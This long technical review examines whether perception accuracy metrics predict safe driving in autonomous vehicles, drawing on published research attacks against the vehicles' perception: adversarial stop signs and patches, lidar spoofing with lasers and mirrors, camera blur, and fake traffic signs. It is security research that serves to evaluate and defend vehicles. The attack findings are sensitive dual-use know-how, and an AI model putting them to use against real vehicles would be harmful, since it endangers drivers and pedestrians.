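In simulation, they generally do. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving system and ran each one on 36 routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They then compared each detector's accuracy with its collisions and its driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions. The correlations were high:

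| Measure of the detector | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With only 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 0.93, so the order of the rows is uncertain. The team included a half-trained copy of each of its eight designs to get more variation in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Accuracy is still a useful first filter because it takes about four minutes to compute, while a driving test of one detector takes three days.

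When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, the correlation with collisions rose to 0.955. The correlation with the driving score fell, because the weighting favours defensive vehicles that complete less of the route. All the tests used one planner. The system received its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so the correlations don't cover errors in detecting lanes or lights.

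### Weighting errors by danger

One way to separate the pedestrian from the parked car is to calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake for each. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* uses

*a = Δv² / 2(R − Δv·t)*

where Δ*v* is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. This is DRAC with a delay before braking. At 10 m/s, a stationary object 10 m ahead requires 7.1 m/s², close to an emergency stop, and one 50 m ahead requires 1.1 m/s². For a missed object, the metric takes the highest braking demand while the object remains undetected, and also allows for the object's acceleration. For a phantom, it adds up the unnecessary braking over the phantom's lifetime.

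In tests of three perception systems on two data sets, between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds for critical errors. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (about 36,000 compared with about 40,000), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have caused 50 per cent more unnecessary braking.

The method works without a planner or a map. On nuScenes, around 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. The paper therefore recommends using the metrics to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

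The direction of an error matters too. If a truck is 20 m ahead, estimates of 18 m and 22 m are both off by 2 m, but only the 22 m estimate could make the planner brake too late. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) multiply two quantities for each detected object. The first is the share of the object's outline, seen from the vehicle, that the predicted box covers. The second is the ratio of true to predicted distance for the object's near side, capped at 1. For distance, the truck gets about 0.91 when placed at 22 m and 1 when placed at 18 m. Because the product covers only detected objects, they average it with NDS to account for missed objects and phantoms.

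In an earlier simulation by the same team, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for the combined score. Liao and colleagues also trained an end-to-end driving model to pay more attention to the near side of objects, which cut its collision rate by almost 30 per cent. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) applies a similar idea to average precision. Its metric rejects a match if the detector places the object's nearest surface too far beyond the true one, and it leaves out hidden objects.

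### A combined score for objects and lanes

A missed car in the next lane is more dangerous if the vehicle has also misjudged where its own lane runs. In December 2025, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, proposed a single score for both kinds of error. It builds on *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, which uses RSS distances to decide which objects matter. The new score replaces RSS with a criticality *C* between 0 and 1:

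*C = 1 / (1 + e<sup>3(TTC − 2.5)</sup>)*

This gives 0.99 at a TTC of 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. The team calculates similar values for near passes and for vehicles approaching from behind, and keeps the highest. A pedestrian at walking pace gets a criticality of 1 within 5 to 6 m of the vehicle, because people on foot can change direction suddenly.

As printed, the rule for near passes takes the larger of a time term and a distance term, so an object can count as critical if the pass will be either close or soon. For example, a parked car in the next lane can get a criticality near 1 while it is still 50 m away.

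The second component is severity *I*, which comes from statistical models of real crashes. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, the model gives an 80 per cent chance of death or serious injury, which the scheme converts to a severity of 0.64. At 30 km/h, the chance is 34 per cent and the severity is 0.27. The paper treats any chance below 50 per cent as no predicted harm to the pedestrian, which is lenient given that the risk at 30 km/h is about one in three.

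The object score gives the worst error 16 times the normal weight and the second worst 4 times:

*S<sub>obj</sub> = 1 − (16w<sub>0</sub> + 4w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + …) / (16c<sub>0</sub> + 4c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + …)*

Here *c* is an object's criticality and *w* is criticality times severity. Presumably *w* is zero for detected objects, since otherwise perfect detection could not score 1. If the vehicle fails to detect the pedestrian at 50 km/h and nothing else nearby is critical, the score is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, or "very bad" on the paper's five-step scale. If it also correctly detects ten other objects with a criticality of 1, the score rises to 0.65, or "good", although the pedestrian is in the same danger. A serious miss at a busy junction can therefore still receive a good score.

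A separate lane score depends on how far ahead the vehicle detects its lane, how far the detected lane strays sideways, and whether it strays into oncoming traffic. A formula that favours the worse result combines the two:

*S = 1 − {[(1 − S<sub>obj</sub>)<sup>5</sup> + (1 − S<sub>lane</sub>)<sup>5</sup>] / 2}<sup>1/5</sup>*

With an object score of 0.36 and perfect lanes, this gives 0.44, while a plain average would give 0.68. A final step lowers the result if a missed object lies inside a wrongly detected lane. It raises the result slightly if one kind of error makes the other harmless, for example if the missed object is in the next lane and the vehicle has correctly detected its own lane.

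The team tested the score on 159 scenarios (4,995 frames) from DeepAccident, a set of simulated traffic accidents. In each scenario, the vehicle collides with another road user. Precision averaged 0.996 and recall 0.95, while the object score averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02.

In one scenario, a vehicle approaching a junction fails to detect a car coming from the left, which then hits it. Over 28 frames, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car came closer. But the F1 score, an ordinary accuracy measure that combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the vehicle detected most of the other objects. The lane results were similar, with an average F1 score of 0.87 and an average safety score of 0.54.

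Gamerdinger and colleagues generated these detections with statistical models of a lidar and a lane detector, which they built so that they could create dangerous misses. The test therefore confirms that the formula reacts to such misses, but they did not check whether low scores predict crashes better than other measures do. The score also doesn't include traffic signs, which they plan to add, so a misread stop sign would not change it.

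### Would the plan change?

Researchers can measure how perception errors change a planner's output instead of estimating danger with a formula. Philion, Kar and Fidler introduced this approach in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives a probability for every place the vehicle might be over the next few seconds. The score, called PKL, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if the detection errors make no difference to the plan. In their tests, people without special training agreed with PKL significantly more often than with existing detection metrics.

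Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared PKL with a metric that weights each object by its distance, its time to collision and whether its path crosses the vehicle's. On 894 moments from nuScenes, the two metrics had a rank correlation of only 0.32. In one scene, where the vehicle was turning right at a junction, the researchers deleted the nearest car from a detector's output. The danger-weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.72, as it should. PKL improved from 3.67 to 3.31, because the plan made without the car happened to be closer to the plan based on the true objects.

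PKL measures changes in the plan, even when they don't make it more dangerous. A phantom that causes a detour can change the plan more than a missed pedestrian does. Rønnestad and colleagues found that phantoms had more effect on PKL and missed objects had more effect on the danger-weighted score, and they recommend using both measures. Schreier and colleagues' results also give little reason to rely on the planner alone, because changes in the planned path predicted collisions less well than average precision did. However, they used a simpler measure of change than PKL.

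A score tied to one planner must be recomputed when the planner changes. If an update makes the planner keep further away from parked cars, missing a parked car will count as a more serious error, even though the detector is the same. Two companies with different planners can't compare their scores either. A score based on distance or braking avoids these problems, but it can't account for a planner that handles some errors well and others badly.

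### Working back from a crash

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, derive their metrics from a safety case. They start with a crash, work out which sequence of perception errors could cause it, and count only those errors. Their example is a vehicle approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h with PointPillars, a lidar detector:

1. Physics calculations and simulation show that the vehicle can crash if it stops braking for 0.48 seconds at the worst moment. At ten frames per second, that is five frames.
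2. The tracker remembers a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames.
3. In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error, the rates could be as high as 6.7 and 11 per cent.
4. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is at most 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones.

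The upper limit is about one crash in 10,000 approaches, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs. The example assumes an approach every 500 m, so this is one crash per 5,000 km. The true rate should be much lower, because the calculation treats any 14 misses as a crash, and most of the total comes from the crowded scenes, which had only 67 test frames.

The estimate of 1 in 87,000 for 14 misses is weak because it assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if a detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably keep missing it. The chance of 14 misses is then closer to the chance of one, which is several per cent. An attack that hides a car throughout the vehicle's approach would break the assumption in the same way.

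This kind of metric also depends on the rest of the vehicle. If engineers change the detector, they only have to measure the miss rates again on the same test frames. But the figure of 14 depends on the tracker, the brakes and the frame rate, so they have to recalculate it if any of those change. For example, if a new tracker dropped a car after four missed frames, nine misses would be enough.

### High scores that end in a collision

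The correlations between accuracy and driving performance come from detectors making their usual errors. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) examines how high a perception score can be while the vehicle still crashes. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues at Five AI, a British developer of self-driving software, tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios.

Their search altered the list of objects that the planner received. It first looked for a vehicle whose disappearance from the list would cause a collision, then for the shortest disappearance that would still cause one. Next, it made small random changes, such as replacing a missed detection with a slightly misplaced one. It kept a change only if the perception score rose and the collision still happened.

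The team used NDS and a variant, NDS-t, which averages NDS with 1 minus the longest unbroken share of any vehicle's track that is missing. NDS-t penalises long gaps because a tracker can bridge short ones. The search for a high NDS produced these collisions:

| Scenario | Missed detections | Average position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle in lane | 148 of 475 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
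| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 67 of 682 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 22 of 728 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Right turn | 27 of 627 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Left turn across traffic | 1 of 390 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

Most of the constructed errors scored above the 99th percentile of results on nuScenes drives for BEVFusion, a leading camera and lidar detector. In the left turn, a single missed detection and an average position error of 6 cm were enough to cause a collision. The errors occurred mostly when the vehicles were close together, but NDS averages over the whole drive and ignores timing. When the search maximised NDS-t instead, it still found collisions in all five scenarios, with scores from 0.88 to 0.97 or higher.

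The comparison with BEVFusion favours the constructed errors, because real detectors also make errors in size and speed. The search changed only positions, orientations and whether a vehicle was detected. Sizes and speeds stayed correct, and the study didn't use attributes, so three of the five error terms earned full marks, worth 0.3 of the score. This helps to explain how a drive with almost a third of its detections missing could score 0.81.

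It is unclear how likely such errors are in normal driving. Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system until it survived 100 simulated drives per scenario with typical BEVFusion errors. By the 3/*n* rule, that still allows a collision rate of up to 3 per cent. The constructed errors were fairly plausible under a statistical model of BEVFusion's errors. But when the researchers added random noise to them, most of the collisions soon disappeared, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. Each failure therefore depends on a fairly exact combination of errors, and the researchers could not estimate how many such combinations exist or their total probability.

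The tests covered only cars and modular systems, and the other vehicles followed fixed paths without reacting. More importantly, the researchers wrote the errors directly into the planner's input and did not look for a sticker, light signal or altered image that would make a real detector produce them. The study therefore shows a weakness in the metric but not a working attack, which would have to produce the right errors through the sensors at the right moment.

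## When does an attack on perception become a driving failure?

A false sensor reading has to pass through several modules before it reaches the planner, whereas Sadeghi and colleagues gave the planner errors directly. Any of those modules may correct or discard the reading. If someone alters the stop sign at the junction so that the detector misses it in most video frames, the robotaxi may still stop, because a few good frames were enough for the tracker or because the sign is on the map.

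### Tracing an error through the vehicle

Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 121 papers on sensor attacks and drew a diagram, called a system error propagation graph, for each type of attack. Each graph starts with the attacker's action, passes through the errors inside the vehicle, and ends with a physical outcome such as a collision or hard braking. Each arrow has a condition, such as the camera's result outweighing the lidar's.

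They also grade the errors by precision (how closely the attacker controls the error), continuity (how reliably it lasts from frame to frame) and distance (how far from the vehicle it appears). Fixed rules connect the grades to the arrows. An attack that works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames gets at most medium continuity. Medium continuity is enough to mislead the tracker, but misleading the prediction module takes high continuity. A collision or hard braking requires an error close to the vehicle.

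An attacker can use laser pulses to make a lidar report a car that isn't there. If the phantom appears directly in front of the vehicle, the planner brakes hard, but current lidars make it difficult to fake an object within 5 m. A phantom further away can have the same effect if it seems to move. The tracker gives it a path, the prediction module extends that path into the vehicle's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. Zhang and his co-authors consider this second attack more feasible, although the phantom has to last for many frames. In both attacks, the system must also fail to reject the phantom when it compares the lidar and camera data.

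The graphs contain no probabilities, so they show the conditions an attack must meet but not how often it meets them. Two experts drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty.

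### What stops an error

Sensor fusion is the most obvious obstacle. If an attack removes the cyclist from the lidar data, the camera may still detect the cyclist. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey, researchers had tested only 4 against a system with sensor fusion. Fusion doesn't always stop an attack, because some attacks use a single object to deceive both camera and lidar, and others cause the system to accept the false lidar result. Fusion also helps less with signs, since lidar can't read lettering. The second source for signs is the map, and the survey's graph for hidden signs applies only to vehicles without map data.

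Tracking often filters out brief perception errors. Trackers allow for occasional missed detections, so an attack that hides an object has to hide it almost continuously. In earlier work by one of the survey's authors, sustaining a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

Attackers also lack precision because weather, light and the vehicle's movement change what the sensor records, and outsiders rarely know the vehicle's software. One published attack uses the target vehicle's lidar data to calculate false satellite-navigation positions, but an attacker is unlikely to have that data.

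Perception errors close to the vehicle have the most immediate effect, but nearby objects are harder to hide or fake because they fill more of the image and return more lidar points. One attack made an object vanish from lidar at 5 m but became less effective as the object came closer.

Researchers often test attacks on a few connected neural networks, but real driving software contains much more, according to the survey. Apollo, an open-source ADS from China's Baidu, uses its neural prediction model only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Elsewhere it assumes that vehicles follow their lane. It also smooths objects' tracks and may not predict any movement for an object that is barely moving. One attack made a research system forecast that a parked car would drive off. The same attack would have no forecast to corrupt in Apollo, because Apollo would not make one for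 that car.

An error that reaches the planner may still do no harm. A missed stop sign leads to a crash only if someone is crossing, whereas a phantom obstacle in the lane makes the car stop almost anywhere.

### What makes an error grow

The modules that filter out some errors can enlarge others. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on recorded nuScenes drives with three small faults:

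- They changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use.
- They delayed the lidar data by one second. The fused detector then missed a vehicle 10 m ahead.
- They shifted the vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. All other road users then appeared in the wrong place, and in one case the software predicted that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle.

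A wrong label lasting half a second would hardly change average precision over a whole drive, and an error in the vehicle's own position can cause wrong predictions even when the detector works perfectly. The team inserted the faults in software and didn't run a planner, so the demonstrations don't show a driving failure. They do show that the size of an error at the detector doesn't reliably indicate its size later in the pipeline.

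### Accuracy and safe driving under attack

An experiment from 2021 measured both ends of the chain. Jindi Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked two detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, which locate objects with a pair of cameras. They used 600 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of drives recorded in Germany. A planner received the detected objects and looked for a path to a point 15 m away, in the same lane or a neighbouring one. The team then checked the path against the real objects. Their main index was

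*safe-driving rate = share of scenes with a path × (1 − collision rate)*

where the collision rate is the share of planned paths that hit something.

One attack, a perturbation, changed every pixel in the image by too little for a person to notice. The other pasted a small patch into the image, like a poster at the roadside. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector in both cases. The table gives AP on the benchmark's easy level and the driving results for staying in lane. The perturbation is the weakest one tested, and the patch lies in the part of the image the vehicle is heading for.

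| Detector and attack | AP | Path found | Collision rate | Safe-driving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, no attack | 70.94% | 96.5% | 0.7% | 95.8% |
| DSGN, small changes to every pixel | 21.99% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 96.0% |
| DSGN, patch | 64.96% | 96.7% | 0.9% | 95.8% |
| Stereo R-CNN, no attack | 56.47% | 96.4% | 1.1% | 95.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch | 47.82% | 57.5% | 4.7% | 54.7% |

The pixel changes cut DSGN's AP by more than two-thirds but had no measurable effect on lane keeping. A patch lowered Stereo R-CNN's AP by less than 9 points, yet its safe-driving rate fell by 41 points. DSGN lost 6 points of AP to its own patch with no change in driving, so similar losses in accuracy can have very different effects on driving.

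Jindi Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to where the phantoms appeared. The pixel changes mostly created phantoms at the roadside, which count as false detections but which the vehicle can drive past. The patch created phantoms at its own location. In one comparison, Stereo R-CNN's safe-driving rate was 74 per cent when the patch lay in the direction of travel and 90 per cent when it lay elsewhere, about the same as with no patch. KITTI's matching rule probably contributed too, because it requires a 70 per cent overlap and so counts slightly displaced boxes as misses.

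In most of the scenes counted as "unsafe", the planner found no path. With the patch, the number of scenes without a path rose from about 22 to 255, while collisions rose from about 6 to 16. The safe-driving rate counts both failures the same way, although a vehicle without a path would presumably stop, which can be dangerous in traffic but is different from driving into something.

The claim that accuracy and safety are "decoupled" is also slightly overstated. The strongest pixel changes more than tripled the collision rate for moving one lane to the right, from 1.7 to 5.9 per cent for DSGN and from 3.3 to 11.3 per cent for Stereo R-CNN. DSGN's safe-driving rate for the same manoeuvre fell only from 83.0 to 79.7 per cent, because that rate mostly reflects how often the planner fails to find a path. Even with perfect object lists, about 15 per cent of these lane changes failed.

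The experiment tested single moments without a tracker, so a phantom object in one frame counted as much as one lasting several seconds, and the vehicle had no later chance to correct its plan.

### Stop signs that vanish too early

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) included the missing modules in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed full-size stop signs carrying attack patterns from earlier papers and filmed them on a real road from 45 m down to 4 m. They measured how often each of four detectors missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a vehicle with a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers driving towards a stop sign, and the software randomly removed the sign from the detections at the measured rates.

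Four of the five combinations of attack and detector had component-level success rates between 41 and 71 per cent, and the fifth had a rate of 5 per cent. None of the five made the vehicle cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

At 30 mph, the vehicle needs about 15 m to stop. One of the attacks hid the sign well at long range, but between 15 and 20 m the detector still found it in 90 per cent of frames. Trackers typically accept an object after three or four consecutive detections, and at that rate the detector has a 67 per cent chance of finding the sign in four frames in a row. The tracker had therefore accepted the sign before the vehicle had to brake.

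The highest success rate, 71.2 per cent, came from an attack on YOLOv2, an older detector. The detection rates behind it are revealing:

| Distance | Untouched sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 0% | 0% |

The success rate is the average share of misses over all nine ranges. Five of those ranges are beyond 20 m, where the detector couldn't find even an ordinary stop sign, so they count as almost complete successes. By the same calculation, an untouched sign has a "success rate" of 66.4 per cent. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack made a real difference only within 10 m, which is about the distance a car needs to stop at 25 mph.

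Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances between where the system can first detect the sign and where the vehicle must start braking. They tested the new versions only on the six combinations of detector and speed in which the vehicle always stopped for an untouched sign.

| Detector | Success over all distances | Success over critical distances | Average violation rate |
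|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 63% |

Across the six combinations, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points, but it varied widely with speed. For YOLOv5, the vehicle crossed the line in every run at 35 mph but in only one of ten at 25 mph, and that one required a further adjustment to the attack. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 still had a lower overall success rate than the original attack on YOLOv2, which had caused no violations.

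### How far the stop-sign result extends

The zero violation rate depends on the vehicle's settings. In a further test with YOLOv5 at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues tried three tracker settings and two braking strengths. The original attack caused violations in 18 per cent of runs on average, and all the violations occurred with gentle braking. At 6 m/s², a car going 35 mph needs about 20 m to stop, and at that distance the detector usually found the sign. At 3.4 m/s² it needs 36 m, and at that distance the attack hid the sign almost completely. Gentler, more comfortable braking therefore made the vehicle easier to attack, even with the same detector and sign.

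The result doesn't extend to pedestrians either. An existing attack, which uses a patterned T-shirt to hide its wearer, caused collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs when used unmodified. At 35 mph, the rate was between 60 and 100 per cent, depending on the detector. Redesigning the pattern for the whole system raised the average collision rate to 82 per cent.

The simulation may also have made tracking too easy because it removed the sign independently in each frame. The same assumption weakened Salay and colleagues' estimate for lidar. Suppose a tracker forgets an object after six missed frames in a row, and an attack succeeds in 60 per cent of frames. The chance that six particular consecutive frames are all missed is about 5 per cent if the misses are independent, but close to 60 per cent if one miss nearly always leads to the next.

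However, the simulated vehicle relied only on a camera. A vehicle with the stop sign on its map could stop even if the redesigned attack worked perfectly.

### Why component scores err in both directions

The stop-sign study found high attack success but no violations, and the KITTI study found a small loss of accuracy but a large loss of safe driving. Both results follow from how the metrics average errors. AP counts a phantom on the pavement the same as one in the lane, and the usual attack success rate counts a sign missed at 45 m the same as one missed at the last point where braking would help. These metrics therefore overstate the danger of attacks that cause many errors in harmless places and understate the danger of attacks that cause a few lasting errors in the vehicle's path.

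An attack's success rate over the critical distances is a better guide, since it was low for the attacks that failed and much higher for those that worked. But the detector alone isn't enough to calculate it, because it also depends on the vehicle's speed, brakes and tracker. The braking test showed how much one of these can change the result.

The stop-sign result is a reason to test the whole vehicle in a closed loop, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites it as a central motivation for doing so on real hardware. End-to-end systems need such tests too, since *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that open-loop error alone could not fully capture the consequences for safety. But a single crash in a closed-loop test reveals little about the other situations in which an attack could be dangerous. Curran and colleagues note that the few studies that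 do demonstrate dangerous driving rarely explore the range of situations in which it could happen, and they call for a systematic analysis.

### Sign recognition in commercial cars

Many ordinary cars read traffic signs and show them to the driver. Researchers can buy and test these systems but can't inspect how they work internally. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. Altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving.

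In broader tests presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, researchers tried published attacks on several commercial systems. Overall success rates were much lower than expected. Some attacks worked reliably against particular functions, but they did not carry over to others. The researchers identified one likely cause, which they call spatial memorization. Once a system has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it, even if the sign is no longer visible to the camera.

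This memory affects hidden signs and fake signs in opposite ways. Suppose an attack succeeds in a share *p* of frames, the system looks at *n* frames, and one detection is enough to store a sign. If the frames are independent, then

*P(sign stays hidden) = p<sup>n</sup>*  and  *P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

With *p* = 0.7 and ten frames, the real sign stays hidden in 3 per cent of approaches, while the fake one appears in practically all of them. Real systems probably require more than one detection, and real frames are not independent, so the gap will be smaller, but usually in the same direction. The same component-level success rate can therefore mean near-certain failure for one attack and near-certain success for another. The NDSS researchers built this memory into new success measures and found that some earlier claims did not hold up.

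A follow-up on fake signs, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes images that sign recognition reports as a particular traffic sign but that people don't see as one. In the paper's evaluation, the leading earlier method of making natural-looking images succeeded in only 15.3 per cent of cases. Earlier attacks also transfer poorly between systems, which limits their effect on commercial cars. According to the paper, a false stop sign could cause an emergency stop in fast traffic. This could happen only in a car that acts on the signs it reads, not in one that displays them and leaves the decision to the driver.

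Some driver-assistance functions offer less protection against such attacks because they act directly on perception. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites earlier work in which patches on the road surface caused lane-centring systems to steer cars out of their lane before a driver could react.

### Phantoms that stop the whole vehicle

The clearest recent system-level results concern phantoms. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used mirrors to create false lidar reflections in front of a real vehicle driving in fully autonomous mode with a safety driver on board. The planner consistently treated the phantom as a real obstacle. In one arrangement, the phantom appeared only when the vehicle was within a few metres of the mirrors, and the vehicle braked abruptly. In another, the software labelled the phantom "unknown", but the vehicle still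 made a full emergency stop. An accuracy score that covers only named classes, such as cars and pedestrians, would not count that phantom.

*MirrorGuard* (2026) simulated a similar attack that led to collisions. Autoware drove a vehicle in the CARLA simulator with another car behind it. The detector classified the reflection as a car, and the tracker put the probability that this car existed close to 1. As the vehicle came closer, the detector's confidence fell and the tracker deleted the "car", but each scan still contained between 104 and 278 false lidar points. The planner stopped the vehicle in every attacked run and in none of the others. The car behind, whose simulated driver had a reaction time of 1.75 seconds, hit it every time.

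The same tests included a defence that filters out most of the false points. At one mirror angle, 22 to 40 false points remained in each run, too few to form a track. The vehicle drove as fast as it did without the mirror, and the car behind never came closer than 2 m.

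## Which driving scores fall under attack, and by how much?

The mirror tests counted emergency stops and rear-end collisions, which are easy to interpret. Developers of end-to-end systems usually compare their models by a single composite score. Two of the most common scores come from the CARLA simulator and NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 recorded these scores, and some simpler measures, with and without an attack.

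### The CARLA driving score

The driving score multiplies two numbers:

*driving score = R × P*

*R* is the percentage of the route the vehicle completes. *P* is the infraction penalty, which is 1 for a clean drive and shrinks with every infraction. CARLA's public leaderboard has used two formulas for it. In the older one, each infraction multiplies *P* by a fixed factor *p*. In the newer one, from version 2.1 of the leaderboard, each infraction adds a coefficient *c* to a denominator:

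*older: P = Π p<sub>j</sub><sup>n<sub>j</sub></sup>*  and  *newer: P = 1 / (1 + Σ c<sub>j</sub>n<sub>j</sub>)*

where *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of infractions of type *j*.

| Infraction | Older factor *p* | Newer coefficient *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Running a red light | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.8 | 0.25 |

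The older and newer formulas give nearly the same penalty for hitting one vehicle, 0.6 and 0.59 respectively. After ten such collisions, the older formula gives 0.006 and the newer one 0.125. The score for a very bad drive can therefore differ twentyfold between versions of the leaderboard.

### The NAVSIM score

In NAVSIM, a planner receives the sensor data for one moment and returns a path for the next few seconds. The benchmark then moves a simple model of the car along that path, while all other traffic moves as it did in the recording. The planner never sees the results of its own driving, so the test lies somewhere between open loop and closed loop. The result is the PDM score:

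*PDM = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12*

*NC* is 1 if the vehicle causes no collision and 0 if it does. *DAC* is 1 if the vehicle stays on the drivable surface and 0 otherwise. *EP* measures progress along the route on a scale from 0 to 1. *TTC* is 1 if time-to-collision never falls below a safe limit, and *C* is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

A vehicle that fails only the TTC test scores 7/12, or 0.58, so the failure lowers the score by 0.42. A vehicle that makes no progress but passes everything else also scores 0.58. A dangerously close approach is therefore penalized no more than standing still, while any collision the vehicle causes reduces the score to zero.

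These weights come from the original benchmark. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with a fourth weighted term, for driving in the permitted direction, but doesn't give numerical weights. If that term has any weight, failing TTC lowers the score by a little less than 0.42.

### Camera attacks on two CARLA agents

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop simulation. Both agents combine camera images with lidar. The attacks changed only the camera images, in one of three ways:

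- blur, as if sound waves had disturbed the camera's image stabiliser
- coloured strips, as if from electromagnetic interference
- small digital changes meant to make a detector report ghost objects.

Sahu and colleagues tested an attacker who had no access to the agents and could not query them. They attacked every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame (about twice a second at 20 frames per second). They used the older penalty formula. The table gives the driving scores for half of their 18 attack settings.

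| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, smaller changes | Every frame | 23.4 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, smaller changes | Every 4th | 1.1 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, smaller changes | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Severe interference | Every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
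| Severe interference | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Severe interference | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur caused the largest drop in driving score, more than 99 per cent for Transfuser. The vehicle had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65 per cent of the route. The penalty is consistent with five collisions with vehicles and six with static objects. Under the newer formula, the same drive would score about 7, a drop of 93 per cent.

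Other results are harder to explain. Transfuser kept its perfect score when severe interference hit every fourth frame, but lost almost 80 points when the interference hit only every eleventh. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its 18 attacked drives. It scored much lower without an attack, when it drove so cautiously and stopped so needlessly that it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route. Sahu and colleagues suggest that interference matters only when the strips happen to cover something important.

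Chance is a simpler explanation for much of this. All the drives used the same 1,130 m route, and each score appears to come from a single drive. The simulator is partly random, and a slightly different steering command changes how surrounding traffic behaves from then on. Running one red light lowers the score by 30 points, so a few unlucky seconds can produce most of the differences in the table. The evidence for an effect of blur is more convincing, because both agents did worse the more often blur occurred.

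Very different drives can also get similar scores. Transfuser scored 0.26 under severe interference in every frame, about as bad as in the drive with 11 collisions. Here, though, the vehicle left its lane and got stuck after about 3 m, with no recorded infractions. In five attacked drives, Interfuser completed the route and scored 70, with a penalty equal to that for running one red light. It scored only four points higher in its unattacked drive, in which it broke no rules.

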